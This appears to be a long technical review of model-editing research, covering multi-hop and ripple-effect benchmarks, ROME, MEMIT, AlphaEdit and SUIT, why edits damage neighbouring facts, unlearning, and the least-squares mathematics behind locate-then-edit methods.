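MQuAKE has a set of 9,218 false edits and a set of 1,868 real changes that took place between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 of the false edits in their experiments. Each chain comes with three wordings of its question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

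The edited models did badly even by this lenient standard. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly before the false edits. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. In 91.3% of cases it could recall every fact in the chain individually, so in most of the failures the model had the facts it needed but did not combine them.

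Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the score from 7.4% to 19.9% for ROME and from 7.0% to 11.8% for MEMIT. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were hard-coding answers instead of integrating new knowledge. Their alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a separate store. The model splits the question into parts, answers each part and checks the answer against the most relevant stored edit. MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J and 52.1% with GPT-3.5. With all 3,000 cases in the store at once, GPT-3.5's score fell to 30.9%.

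*RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts worked examples in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. Vicuna-7B scored 87.3% on MQuAKE's false edits with this method, against 20.6% with plain in-context editing. The default examples came from MQuAKE itself, though, so the model had seen the format and style of the test. On RippleEdits the gain was smaller, from 82.0% to 89.8%, and with GPT-J the method (47.5%) did slightly worse than ROME (48.4%).

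A model can also fail a multi-hop question because the edit damaged one of the other facts in the chain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases by also testing the edited and the unedited fact on their own. It scores questions in which the edited fact comes first separately from those in which it comes second, the same distinction as compositionality I and II.

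### Have newer methods closed the gap?

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested three editing methods on the RippleEdits benchmark, making 100 separate edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that other stored facts do not use, and SUIT also narrows the vectors used to compute the change. Scores are the fraction of answers that were correct.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
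|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit scored perfectly on preservation, which tests whether an edit keeps the subject's other siblings, awards and so on, but only about a fifth of the logical consequences followed. Preservation is a fairly easy test, because naming any one of the remaining objects counts as correct. AlphaEdit also lost about 40% on relation specificity, so it did not leave everything else unchanged.

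All three methods scored zero on compositionality II, possibly because they attach the new fact to the vector for the subject's name, and these questions don't contain the name. A model asked about the founder of Paisley Park Records may identify Prince too late, or in the wrong place, for the edit to take effect.

The table doesn't support attributing the low scores for logical generalization to the protection of other knowledge. MEMIT protects other knowledge less than AlphaEdit does, but it scored lower both on changing the facts that should change and on leaving the others unchanged.

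The smaller differences may be due to chance, because popular subjects average only half a preservation question and 2.6 logical generalization questions per edit. The number of usable edits can also shrink quickly. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which followed the same protocol on models that generate text by filling in hidden words, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed the initial check, depending on the model and method. A like-for-like comparison of logical generalization was left with eight or nine edits. MEMIT's 0.131 on aliasing is far below anything in the 2023 results, so its settings, or the edits counted, probably differed.

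### Why some consequences follow and others don't

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the weights. For any question and answer, the *gradient* is a list showing how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would affect the probability of that answer. They measured how similar the gradients of two facts are:

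GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y) ).

The idea is easiest to see for one small training step of size η that makes answer x more likely. The probability of answer y then changes by roughly

η · |∇P(x)| · |∇P(y)| · GradSim(x, y).

If the similarity is high, y rises along with x. If the similarity is near zero, y doesn't change, even if y follows logically from x. This is only a rough guide for ROME and MEMIT, because they calculate their changes differently.

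Qin and colleagues compared gradient similarity with results on RippleEdits for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. On the four criteria where related facts should change, facts whose gradients were more similar to the edited fact's were more likely to update correctly, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

Their failure cases show how little this has to do with logic. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

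- Asked what language he speaks, the edited model tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic".
- Given "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the model also answered "Syria". The gradients of a statement and its negation were very similar, so making one more likely made the other more likely too.
- Edits in one language often had little effect on questions in another. In tests with Chinese and English, the gradient similarity was mostly near zero.

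Qin and colleagues attribute all of these failures to low similarity, but in the negation result the similarity was high and the change was unwanted. Both kinds of failure fit the simpler view that an edit spreads to facts the model stores in a similar way, whether or not those facts should change.

The evidence is correlational and covers only half of the problem. On preservation and relation specificity, gradient similarity did not correlate significantly with how the answers changed, so it did not predict which facts an edit would damage.

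### Unwanted spread between similar vectors

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied the damage that edits do to other facts. They took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata and arranged them in two graphs. One follows the relations in the database, so facts about the same person are close together. The other links facts whose internal vectors are similar. They then edited GPT-2 XL and measured how much the perplexity of the remaining facts rose at different distances from the edits.

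After 200 MEMIT edits in one part of the database, the changes were as follows:

| Distance from an edited fact | Database graph | Similarity graph |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −0.66 | +1.18 |
| Two steps | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| No connection | +2.61 | −0.80 |

Lower perplexity is better, so in the database graph the facts closest to the edits improved slightly and the unconnected ones degraded most. In the similarity graph, the facts closest to the edits degraded most. Testing only the facts connected to the edits in the database would therefore have missed the worst damage.

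Other results in the same experiment are less clear. After 200 ROME edits, perplexity on direct neighbours rose by more than 200 in both graphs, with the larger rise in the database graph. By then ROME had broken the model so badly that a fact's distance from the edit made little difference. The study used only one small model, but its main finding agrees with the later results on unlearning in *GONE*.

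Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by retraining the most affected facts. Retraining five of them lowered perplexity overall, but retraining ten was slightly worse because the additional edits caused more damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses less computation to look for vulnerable facts. It compares the internal vectors of each pair of facts, which requires only a partial run of the model for each fact and no gradients.

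### Adding the consequences by rule

If the consequences of an edit don't follow on their own, an editor can insert them too, as *ChainEdit* does (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for relations that often occur together. For example, people born in a city usually have the nationality of its country, which gives a rule for deriving nationality from birthplace. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules. The researchers then used a language model to assess how generally each rule holds. About 180 passed, and they selected from these by hand.

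Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice (the names come from the original example). Under one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of their father. ChainEdit therefore asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", gets "Mary", and inserts two facts together, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary. If the model is wrong about the spouse, the method writes that error into the weights too.

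These are the results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without and with ChainEdit. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT that works better for several edits to the same subject.

| Editing method | Edit success | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% → 90.0% | 18.6% → 58.7% | 38.0% → 41.9% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8% → 98.2% | 19.3% → 61.5% | 40.1% → 39.6% |
| Fine-tuning, filtered questions | 100% → 100% | 13.9% → 78.4% | 69.3% → 47.5% |

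Dong and colleagues describe ChainEdit's effect on specificity as small. That is true for the two MEMIT versions, but fine-tuning, which started much higher, lost almost 22 points. Their main results instead show a gain for fine-tuning, from 39.8% to 60.2%. The 39.8% is doubtful because fine-tuning's whole row without ChainEdit is nearly identical to MEMIT-Merge's, and fine-tuning alone scored about 70% on all three of their modified question sets. The loss probably occurs because each added consequence is another change to the weights.

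Missing knowledge was not the main problem in logical generalization. When Dong and colleagues removed every question that relied on an intermediate fact the model didn't know, the score with MEMIT-Merge alone barely changed, from 19.3% to 19.5%. This result also answers the objection to RippleEdits that a model may fail because its knowledge differs from Wikidata's.

ChainEdit's gains are probably larger on RippleEdits than they would be elsewhere, because its rules cover the relations in RippleEdits and both the rules and the benchmark come from Wikidata. ChainEdit would still miss consequences that no rule describes.

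### Which belief should give way?

Some rules allow more than one consequence. Given the rule that siblings have the same father, an edit that makes Alice and Carol siblings could mean either that Alice's father becomes Carol's or that Carol's father becomes Alice's. Dong and colleagues note that the right one depends on which family adopted the other's child.

RippleEdits has the same difficulty. In the Prince example, his mother should stay the same after an edit makes Carminowe his sibling. But one of Cohen and colleagues' rules for logical generalization derives a person's mother from their sibling's mother, which would give Prince the same mother as Carminowe. A question about Prince's mother could therefore be used to test either that the answer stays the same or that it changes.

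Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that such cases reflect a problem beyond flaws in particular benchmarks. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise their beliefs when a new fact contradicts old ones, but they have not agreed on an answer. Logic shows that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which of them to give up. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, Canadian, or from a third country, so no label for "Obama's nationality" would be clearly correct.

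The implications of a new fact also depend on the model's other beliefs, which benchmarks don't usually check. Edits come without context, too. An edit that places the Space Needle in London doesn't specify whether the tower was moved or was always there, and the two stories have different consequences for Seattle. Many consequences are only matters of probability. A model that learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should revise its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts might disagree about the right probability.

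Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise, since it may instead imitate many authors who disagree. Even if it does have beliefs, there is no obvious reason why training it to predict one new sentence would also update the other beliefs that should change.

The objection applies to some criteria more than others. Prince Roger Nelson is the same person as Prince however the edited fact came about, and if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. A model that gets these questions wrong has failed under any interpretation of the edit. The right answers to questions about parents, nationality and location are much more open to dispute, so a benchmark could accept several answers or specify how the edited fact came about.

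Hase and colleagues responded by building a simplified setting in which the right answer can be calculated. They generated sentences from Wikidata entities with known dependencies, such as a link between where people studied and their occupation, and trained a language model on them from scratch. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. This method avoids disputes over labels, but the facts it tests are far simpler than a real model's knowledge.

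Another option is to test on real changes that happened after the model's training. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister, for example, researchers can look up the facts about his household instead of imagining them. The recent edits in RippleEdits and the real changes in MQuAKE both work this way. On the MQuAKE changes, ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact into GPT-J, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. The strangeness of counterfactual edits therefore can't be the main reason that models fail to update related facts. However, real changes cover only some of the edits people want to make. Most of those in MQuAKE concern who holds an office, and Hase and colleagues doubt that new events are representative of older facts that a model has learned incorrectly.

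## Why does damage fall hardest on closely related knowledge?

In several of the experiments above, damage was greatest for facts whose internal vectors were similar to the target's. The arithmetic of a single weight matrix explains much of this pattern.

### One weight matrix, two inputs

Each MLP contains a weight matrix W that turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Editing methods such as ROME treat W as a lookup table. The input, called a key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the output encodes what the model has stored about that subject. To change a fact, these methods find an output m that makes the model give the new answer, then alter W so that k produces m.

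Many alterations would do this. The smallest one, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the entries of W, is

ΔW = (m − Wk) kᵀ / |k|².

Multiplying ΔW by k gives m − Wk, the difference between the desired output and the old one. No smaller change works, because a change can move the output for k by at most its size times |k|, and ΔW moves it by exactly that much.

The model also uses W for every other key. For another key k′, the output shifts by

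ΔW k′ = (m − Wk) (k·k′) / |k|².

The shift points in the same direction as the edit, and the overlap k·k′ determines its size. If both keys have length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity. Suppose the edit requires a correction of m − Wk = (2, −1). The output for a key with a similarity of 0.6 to the target then shifts by (1.2, −0.6), twelve times as much as the shift of (0.1, −0.05) for a key with a similarity of 0.05. The output for a key at right angles to the target doesn't shift.

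If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a landmark whose key has a similarity of 0.6 to the tower's key gets 60% of the same shift. The model may still give its old answer for that landmark if it strongly preferred that answer before the edit. The formula doesn't include meaning, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that an edit can make a statement and its negation more likely together. Practical editing methods modify the formula. ROME uses the covariance of stored keys, and AlphaEdit avoids directions that other facts use, but the shift still depends on the overlap that remains.

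*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured these overlaps, with ROME's covariance adjustment, for 128 subjects from CounterFact in eleven language models. The overlap was near zero for most pairs of subjects but very large for a few. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlapped by more than 0.95. If an edit to that layer changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, it would change Bukovsky's to French too.

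Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related knowledge, but another of their examples suggests a simpler cause. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" have an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. In both pairs, the two names end the same way, and ROME takes its key from the last token of the name. In the first layer, that token's vector contains little information about the earlier tokens. Some of the closest neighbours inside a model may therefore be similar only in spelling.

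### Gradient ascent on a deleted example

Most unlearning methods train the model further instead of calculating one change to a matrix, but *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, from May 2026, finds the same overlap at work. Its simplest case is linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts θ·x for an example x. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, so each step raises the squared error on the deleted example x_f. A step of size η adds 2η · (error on x_f) · x_f to the weights. This multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η|x_f|², and it also changes the error on any retained example x_q. After T steps,

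error on x_q = its original error + (x_q·x_f / |x_f|²) · [(1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1] · original error on x_f.

The first fraction also appears in the matrix edit. With vectors of length 1, a step size of 0.05 and ten steps, the term in square brackets is about 1.59. A retained example with a similarity of 0.6 picks up 0.96 times the deleted example's original error, while one with a similarity of 0.05 picks up 0.08 times that error.

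The paper's theorem compares the result with a model retrained without the deleted example. If the labels contain random noise with variance σ², the average extra squared error on x_q is

(x_q·x_f)² · c · σ²,

plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. The constant c depends on the deleted example and the training steps, but not on x_q. The overlap is squared because the loss is. In the numerical example, the extra loss is about 0.91σ² for the close neighbour and 0.006σ² for the distant one, a ratio of 144. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that really are a linear function plus noise, and more examples than dimensions, so it describes the mechanism rather than a full neural network. Experiments on handwritten digits showed the same tendency. After the deletion of the digit 9, the digits with vectors closest to it lost the most accuracy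 compared with retraining.

### Why training on kept examples misses unseen neighbours

Another common method gives each deleted example a new random label at every training step. With two classes, this teaches the model, on average, to give each class a probability of 50% on those examples. A retrained model would usually give different probabilities and would often classify the examples correctly, as with the circles in Triantafillou and colleagues' toy dataset.

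Training on the random labels therefore teaches the model the wrong answer. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, each step moves the weights only along the vectors of the deleted examples. The model's output on a kept example changes to the extent that the example's vector has a component in those directions.

The usual repair is to train on the kept examples at the same time. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves that in a linear classifier with at least as many dimensions as examples, such training can restore the retrained model's predictions on every kept example and still leave errors on new examples. The following example uses two weights and invented numbers. The score is θ·x, and a score of zero means a probability of 50%.

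| Example | Vector | Score after retraining | Score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Deleted | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Unseen neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Retraining gives the weights (2, 0). Unlearning must keep the first score at 2 and bring the second score to 0, which gives the weights (2, −1.5). The kept example has no second component, so training on it can't correct the second weight. The unseen neighbour uses that weight, and its probability falls from 83% to 67%. A tester who checked only the kept example would find no damage. More kept examples would help only if they covered the direction that the deleted example controls.

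### A local teacher

If wrong labels cause the damage, better labels should reduce it. The ideal label for a deleted example is the retrained model's prediction, but getting it requires retraining. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* approximates it with a small "teacher" network. The teacher trains on the true labels of the kept images whose vectors are closest to the average vector of the deleted ones, then assigns class probabilities to the deleted images. The original model then trains on all the kept images with their true labels and on the deleted images with the teacher's probabilities.

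The main test deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. The teacher learned from 1,000 kept images. Influence unlearning, one of the methods compared, estimates how the deletion would change the weights. All figures are accuracies.

| Method | Deleted couches | Kept couches | Unseen couches | All unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
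| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 71.5% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

The damage doesn't show in overall accuracy. Across all unseen images, influence unlearning came within a point of retraining, but it lost 25 points on kept couch images and almost 18 on unseen ones. The local teacher's results on both deleted and kept couch images were much closer to those of retraining, and it took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

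When the teacher learned from random kept images instead of close ones, the final model recognised 20.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. Copying labels from 1,000 neighbours, without a teacher, gave 67.1%.

Not all the results fit the theory. Random labels matched retraining on unseen couches, where the theorem predicts damage, but fell short on kept couches, where it predicts that training can repair the damage. The local teacher was 6.6 points below retraining on unseen couches. It also did worse when 90% of the couches were deleted, which left it little to learn from. Accuracy on the kept couches fell to 75.6%, compared with 98.8% after retraining, although gradient ascent (32.4%) and influence unlearning (17.6%) did far worse. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't establish how well a local teacher would work in a language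 model.

### More features than dimensions

Storing every fact at right angles to every other would prevent the damage if overlap causes it, but a model has too few dimensions to do this. A space with d dimensions holds at most d directions that are all at right angles. Researchers who study toy networks have found that a network with more features to represent than dimensions gives the features directions that are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement they call *superposition*. For example, three dimensions can hold three features without overlap, but not six.

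The overlap between facts can be small in a high-dimensional space. Llama-2 7B's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Hu and colleagues found that overlaps tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models of the same family, which suggests that larger models store facts with less overlap.

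Superposition alone would spread a little damage over everything. For closely related facts to be damaged most, some pairs of facts must overlap far more than chance would produce, like the few very similar pairs in Hu and colleagues' measurements. Related facts plausibly overlap because they share features, such as being a landmark or being in Paris. Sharing features is also useful because it lets a model apply what it has learned about one landmark to another.

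### Can an edit be both local and general?

A doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, turns superposition into a limit on editing. Its theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The edited matrix stores n facts linearly, so that each key produces its own value.
- There are more facts than dimensions. The ratio α = n/d is greater than 1.
- The keys are nearly at right angles, with overlaps of at most c/√d, where c is a constant close to 1.

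An edit is fully general in this setting if the target's key produces exactly the new value. It is perfectly local if every other key produces the same value as before. The theorem states that no edit can be both, and that a fully general edit from value v to v′ disturbs the other facts on average by at least

(c/√d) · |v′ − v| · (1 − 1/α).

In a space of d dimensions, every vector is a combination of any d independent vectors, so an edit that leaves d independent keys unchanged also leaves the target's key unchanged. More than d other facts will normally include d with independent keys, so an edit normally cannot change the target without disturbing at least one other fact. The minimum size of that disturbance is less certain. It depends on the overlaps being at least a certain size, but the third assumption only sets a maximum, so the proof relies on what is typical.

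"General" also means less here than it might seem to, because the definition doesn't cover entailed facts.

### What the figure of 13 counts

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10, α = 2.1 and an average edit size of 0.87. With these values, one edit disturbs other facts by about 0.0078 on average. Guo sets the tolerable disturbance at 0.1, which allows 12.8 edits (0.1 / 0.0078). This is the number of single-fact edits one layer can take in sequence before the average disturbance to other facts exceeds the tolerance, not the number at which the model collapses. Tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 give 6 to 19 edits.

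In Guo's test on 5,000 trivia facts, Llama-2 7B retained 90.8% after 10 ROME edits, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. These results don't test the formula independently, despite the apparent good agreement, because Guo chose the tolerance to match the point where trivia retention starts to suffer. The formula did worse for MEMIT, which spread its edits over three layers. It predicted a limit of about 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

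The calculation also adds up the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. If the edits are independent, as the proof assumes, many of the disturbances partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits. With the same inputs, the limit then rises from 13 edits to about 85.

Several methods appear to stay stable for far longer. Guo names three with much higher counts and argues that each avoids an assumption of the theorem. This is convincing for NeuralDB, which looks up its edits in an external memory, and plausible for Latent Knowledge Scalpel, which works with features that have been separated from one another. For LyapLock, which constrains its weight updates, Guo says only that the method operates outside the tolerance the theorem considers, an argument that could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample.

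"Stable" also often refers to a measure other than locality. UltraEdit's benchmark average held steady after 3,000 edits, but most of the model's top choices on neighbour prompts had changed, so the result doesn't contradict a theorem about locality. MEMIT's 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J are harder to reconcile with a limit of a few dozen, since they lowered specificity by only about ten points. However, that score is insensitive, and MEMIT computed the edits as a batch rather than one after another. These cases don't refute the impossibility of a perfect edit, but the limit of 13 is at best an estimate for ROME-like edits at one chosen tolerance.

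A limit based on the average fact also fails to protect close neighbours. By the simple matrix formula, a single edit of size 0.87 shifts a key with a similarity of 0.6 by about 0.52, roughly five times the tolerance for that neighbour.

### Representation shattering

The matrix formula treats neighbours one at a time, but the vectors for related facts can form a shape together. In some language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied what editing does to such shapes.

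They arranged 2,048 invented entities on three rings, each in a different random order. Each fact identifies the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. A small two-layer transformer learned these facts with 94% to 99% accuracy, and its internal vectors also formed rings. It could combine two relations in ways it had not seen in training, which suggests that it used the rings and had not just memorised a list.

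Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to insert false facts, and varied how far the new answer was from the old one on the ring. To measure distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after the edit:

R = |D_after − D_before| / |D_before|,

where each D is the table of distances and |D| is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The accuracy columns show the average change in percentage points.

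| Places between old and new answer | Accuracy, edited ring | Accuracy, unrelated ring | Distortion R, edited ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | 27.9 |

Moving an answer to the next place did little harm, but moving it two or more places destroyed most of what the model had learned. Nishi and colleagues call this *representation shattering*. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, differences in distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss. Newer editors distorted the rings less but did not prevent the damage. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on the unrelated ring still fell 66 points when the new answer was four places away.

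"Distance" in this experiment is the distance from the old answer to the new one, not from the edited fact to its neighbours. In the matrix formula, this distance corresponds to the size of the correction m − Wk, while closeness between facts corresponds to the overlap k·k′. A larger correction increases the shift for every overlapping key. The formula alone doesn't predict the sudden collapse between distances of one place and two, so the rest of the network probably amplifies the shift.

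The experiment also gives no evidence that damage falls hardest on neighbours, because unrelated rings lost as much accuracy as the edited one. The model's small size may explain this. Its internal vectors have only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so hardly any fact can be far from the others.

Larger models showed milder versions of the effect. Nishi and colleagues taught 36 false statements about the order of the months to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with answers one, two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell. In GPT-2 XL, an edit that moved Paris to Spain pulled the vectors for other European cities and countries closer together. Moving Paris to the United Kingdom, whose vector is further from France's, distorted them more. Across 25 cities, moving a city to the furthest of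 the candidate countries caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest, a far smaller difference than on the artificial rings.

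## How do editing methods protect other knowledge, and does it last over many edits?

The simplest matrix edit also applies part of the target's shift to every other fact whose key overlaps with the target's key. Most weight-editing methods limit this damage by penalising changes to the matrix's outputs for other keys. Researchers call these methods *locate-then-edit* because they first find where in the model a fact takes effect and then calculate a change to the weights there.

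### From a fact to two vectors

Meng and colleagues located facts by *causal tracing*. They ran the model on a sentence about a subject such as the Space Needle, ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, and then copied internal vectors from the clean run into the noisy one. If copying a vector restored the answer "Seattle", that vector carried information the model needed to produce the answer. This evidence pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the name, where edits also worked best.

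The edit then needs the key k and the desired output m from the matrix formula. The key is the input to the MLP's second weight matrix, W, at that token, and methods usually average it over several texts that mention the subject. To find m, the method keeps the weights fixed and adds an adjustable vector to the hidden state at the same token, then tunes the vector by gradient descent, typically for 25 steps, until the model predicts the new answer. ROME does this for one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT to insert thousands at once.

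### The least-squares formula and λ

Liu and colleagues write the calculation that most of these methods share as one problem. Find the change Δ to the weights that minimises

Σᵢ |(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ|² + λ Σⱼ |Δkⱼ|².

The first sum runs over the facts to edit and measures how far each output is from the desired one. The second runs over knowledge to keep and measures how much each output moves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, without further training:

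Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

- K holds the keys of the facts to edit, one per column.
- M holds the desired outputs, so M − WK is the correction each fact still needs.
- K₀ holds the keys of knowledge to keep. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so methods usually compute these keys from about 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

The product K₀K₀ᵀ measures how heavily the sampled knowledge uses each direction. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and K₀K₀ᵀ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the kept keys use the first dimension heavily and the second very little. The edited fact has the key (0.6, 0.8), and a kept fact has the key (1, 0). Without protection, the kept fact would receive 60% of the correction. With λ = 0.1, it receives 0.8%, and the edited fact still receives 87%. With λ = 10, the edited fact receives only 6%, so the edit probably fails.

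The penalty also moves some of the damage to knowledge that the sample represents poorly, which can end up worse off than it would with no penalty. For example, a fact with the key (0, 1), a direction that is rare in the sample, receives 80% of the correction without the penalty and 108% at λ = 0.1.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of this trade-off. ROME requires an exact fit to the new fact and, within that constraint, disturbs kept keys as little as possible. MEMIT allows a small error in each new fact, so it can solve for a whole batch at once. For a single edit, MEMIT's solution approaches ROME's as λ goes to zero.

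The right λ depends on the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used MEMIT with λ = 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA. These values are large partly because MEMIT multiplies λ by the average of kkᵀ over the sample instead of the sum. Tuning λ by the usual accuracy scores is risky, since those scores hardly changed when Liu and colleagues varied it.

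### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit is designed to avoid the compromise that λ represents by blocking changes along directions that kept knowledge uses, rather than penalising them. It multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix P, which removes the part of any key that lies in those directions and leaves only the part in the *null space* of the kept keys. If P turns every kept key into zero, the edit can't affect those keys, however large the change is.

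The full formula in *AlphaEdit* is

Δ = (M − WK) KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits so that new edits don't overwrite them. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the change.

The following example again has two dimensions. The only kept key is (1, 0), so the projection removes the first component of every key. The size penalty has a weight of 0.1.

| Key of the edited fact | Key after projection | Share of correction the target gets | Shift of the kept fact |
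|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 91% | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 86% | 0 |
| (0.995, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 9% | 0 |

The kept fact is preserved in every row. In the last row, however, the edited fact's key is so similar to the kept key that hardly any of it remains after projection onto the null space. Removing the size penalty would allow the target to be fully corrected, but the weights would have to change ten times as much as in the first row, which would damage facts outside the sample. With a second kept key, such as (0.6, 0.8), the kept keys would span the whole plane. The null space would then contain only zero, and no edit would be possible.

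A real model resembles this last case. The edited matrix in Llama-3 8B takes inputs with 14,336 dimensions, and 100,000 sampled keys would normally leave no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the sampled keys have only small components along it, with an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01. This makes room for edits, but it makes the guarantee approximate rather than exact, and the guarantee still doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

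AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a specificity of 67.9%, while MEMIT had 65.7% and 51.6%. But the unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so even with the projection, AlphaEdit lowered it by more than 21 points.

### Is the projection doing the work?

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the projection matrix that AlphaEdit computes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off, so the matrix was almost the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Switching off the projection while keeping the size penalty left efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity nearly unchanged at most penalty strengths. Making the projection remove more directions raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and paraphrase success, as in the last row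 of the example.

They conclude that the size penalty provides most of the protection. When the penalty's weight was 0.00001, the changes grew by many orders of magnitude as the edits went on, and the model collapsed. The exact weight mattered little between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by no more than 1.6 points on any of three models. The penalty seems mainly to prevent runaway growth in the changes, and it does little to separate one fact from another.

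Yang, Fu and colleagues were developing a rival method, but an experiment on SUIT suggests the same conclusion. Park and colleagues identified directions that are active whatever the subject is. A projection away from kept knowledge should avoid these directions first. But they found that 81% of the effect of AlphaEdit's weight change on CounterFact's neighbour prompts came through them, compared with 68% for MEMIT.

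### SUIT removes what subjects have in common

SUIT keeps AlphaEdit's formula but changes the vectors that go into it. Part of the key vector for the browser Chrome is shared with many other names, for example because they are all proper nouns. An edit that uses this part will also affect those names.

To find the shared part, Park and colleagues computed keys for 10,000 subjects and took the directions that together accounted for 40% of the keys' total squared length in Llama-3 (60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5). If the columns of U are these directions, the new key is

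k′ = k − UUᵀk.

SUIT also narrows the correction. It looks for two directions in the hidden state h, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the old one, and swaps how strongly h points along each:

δ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁) w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂) w₂.

If an edit changes the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple, the signal for "Apple" rises to about the level that "Google" had, and the signal for "Google" falls. The rest of the hidden state doesn't change. However, each direction also affects the other answer somewhat.

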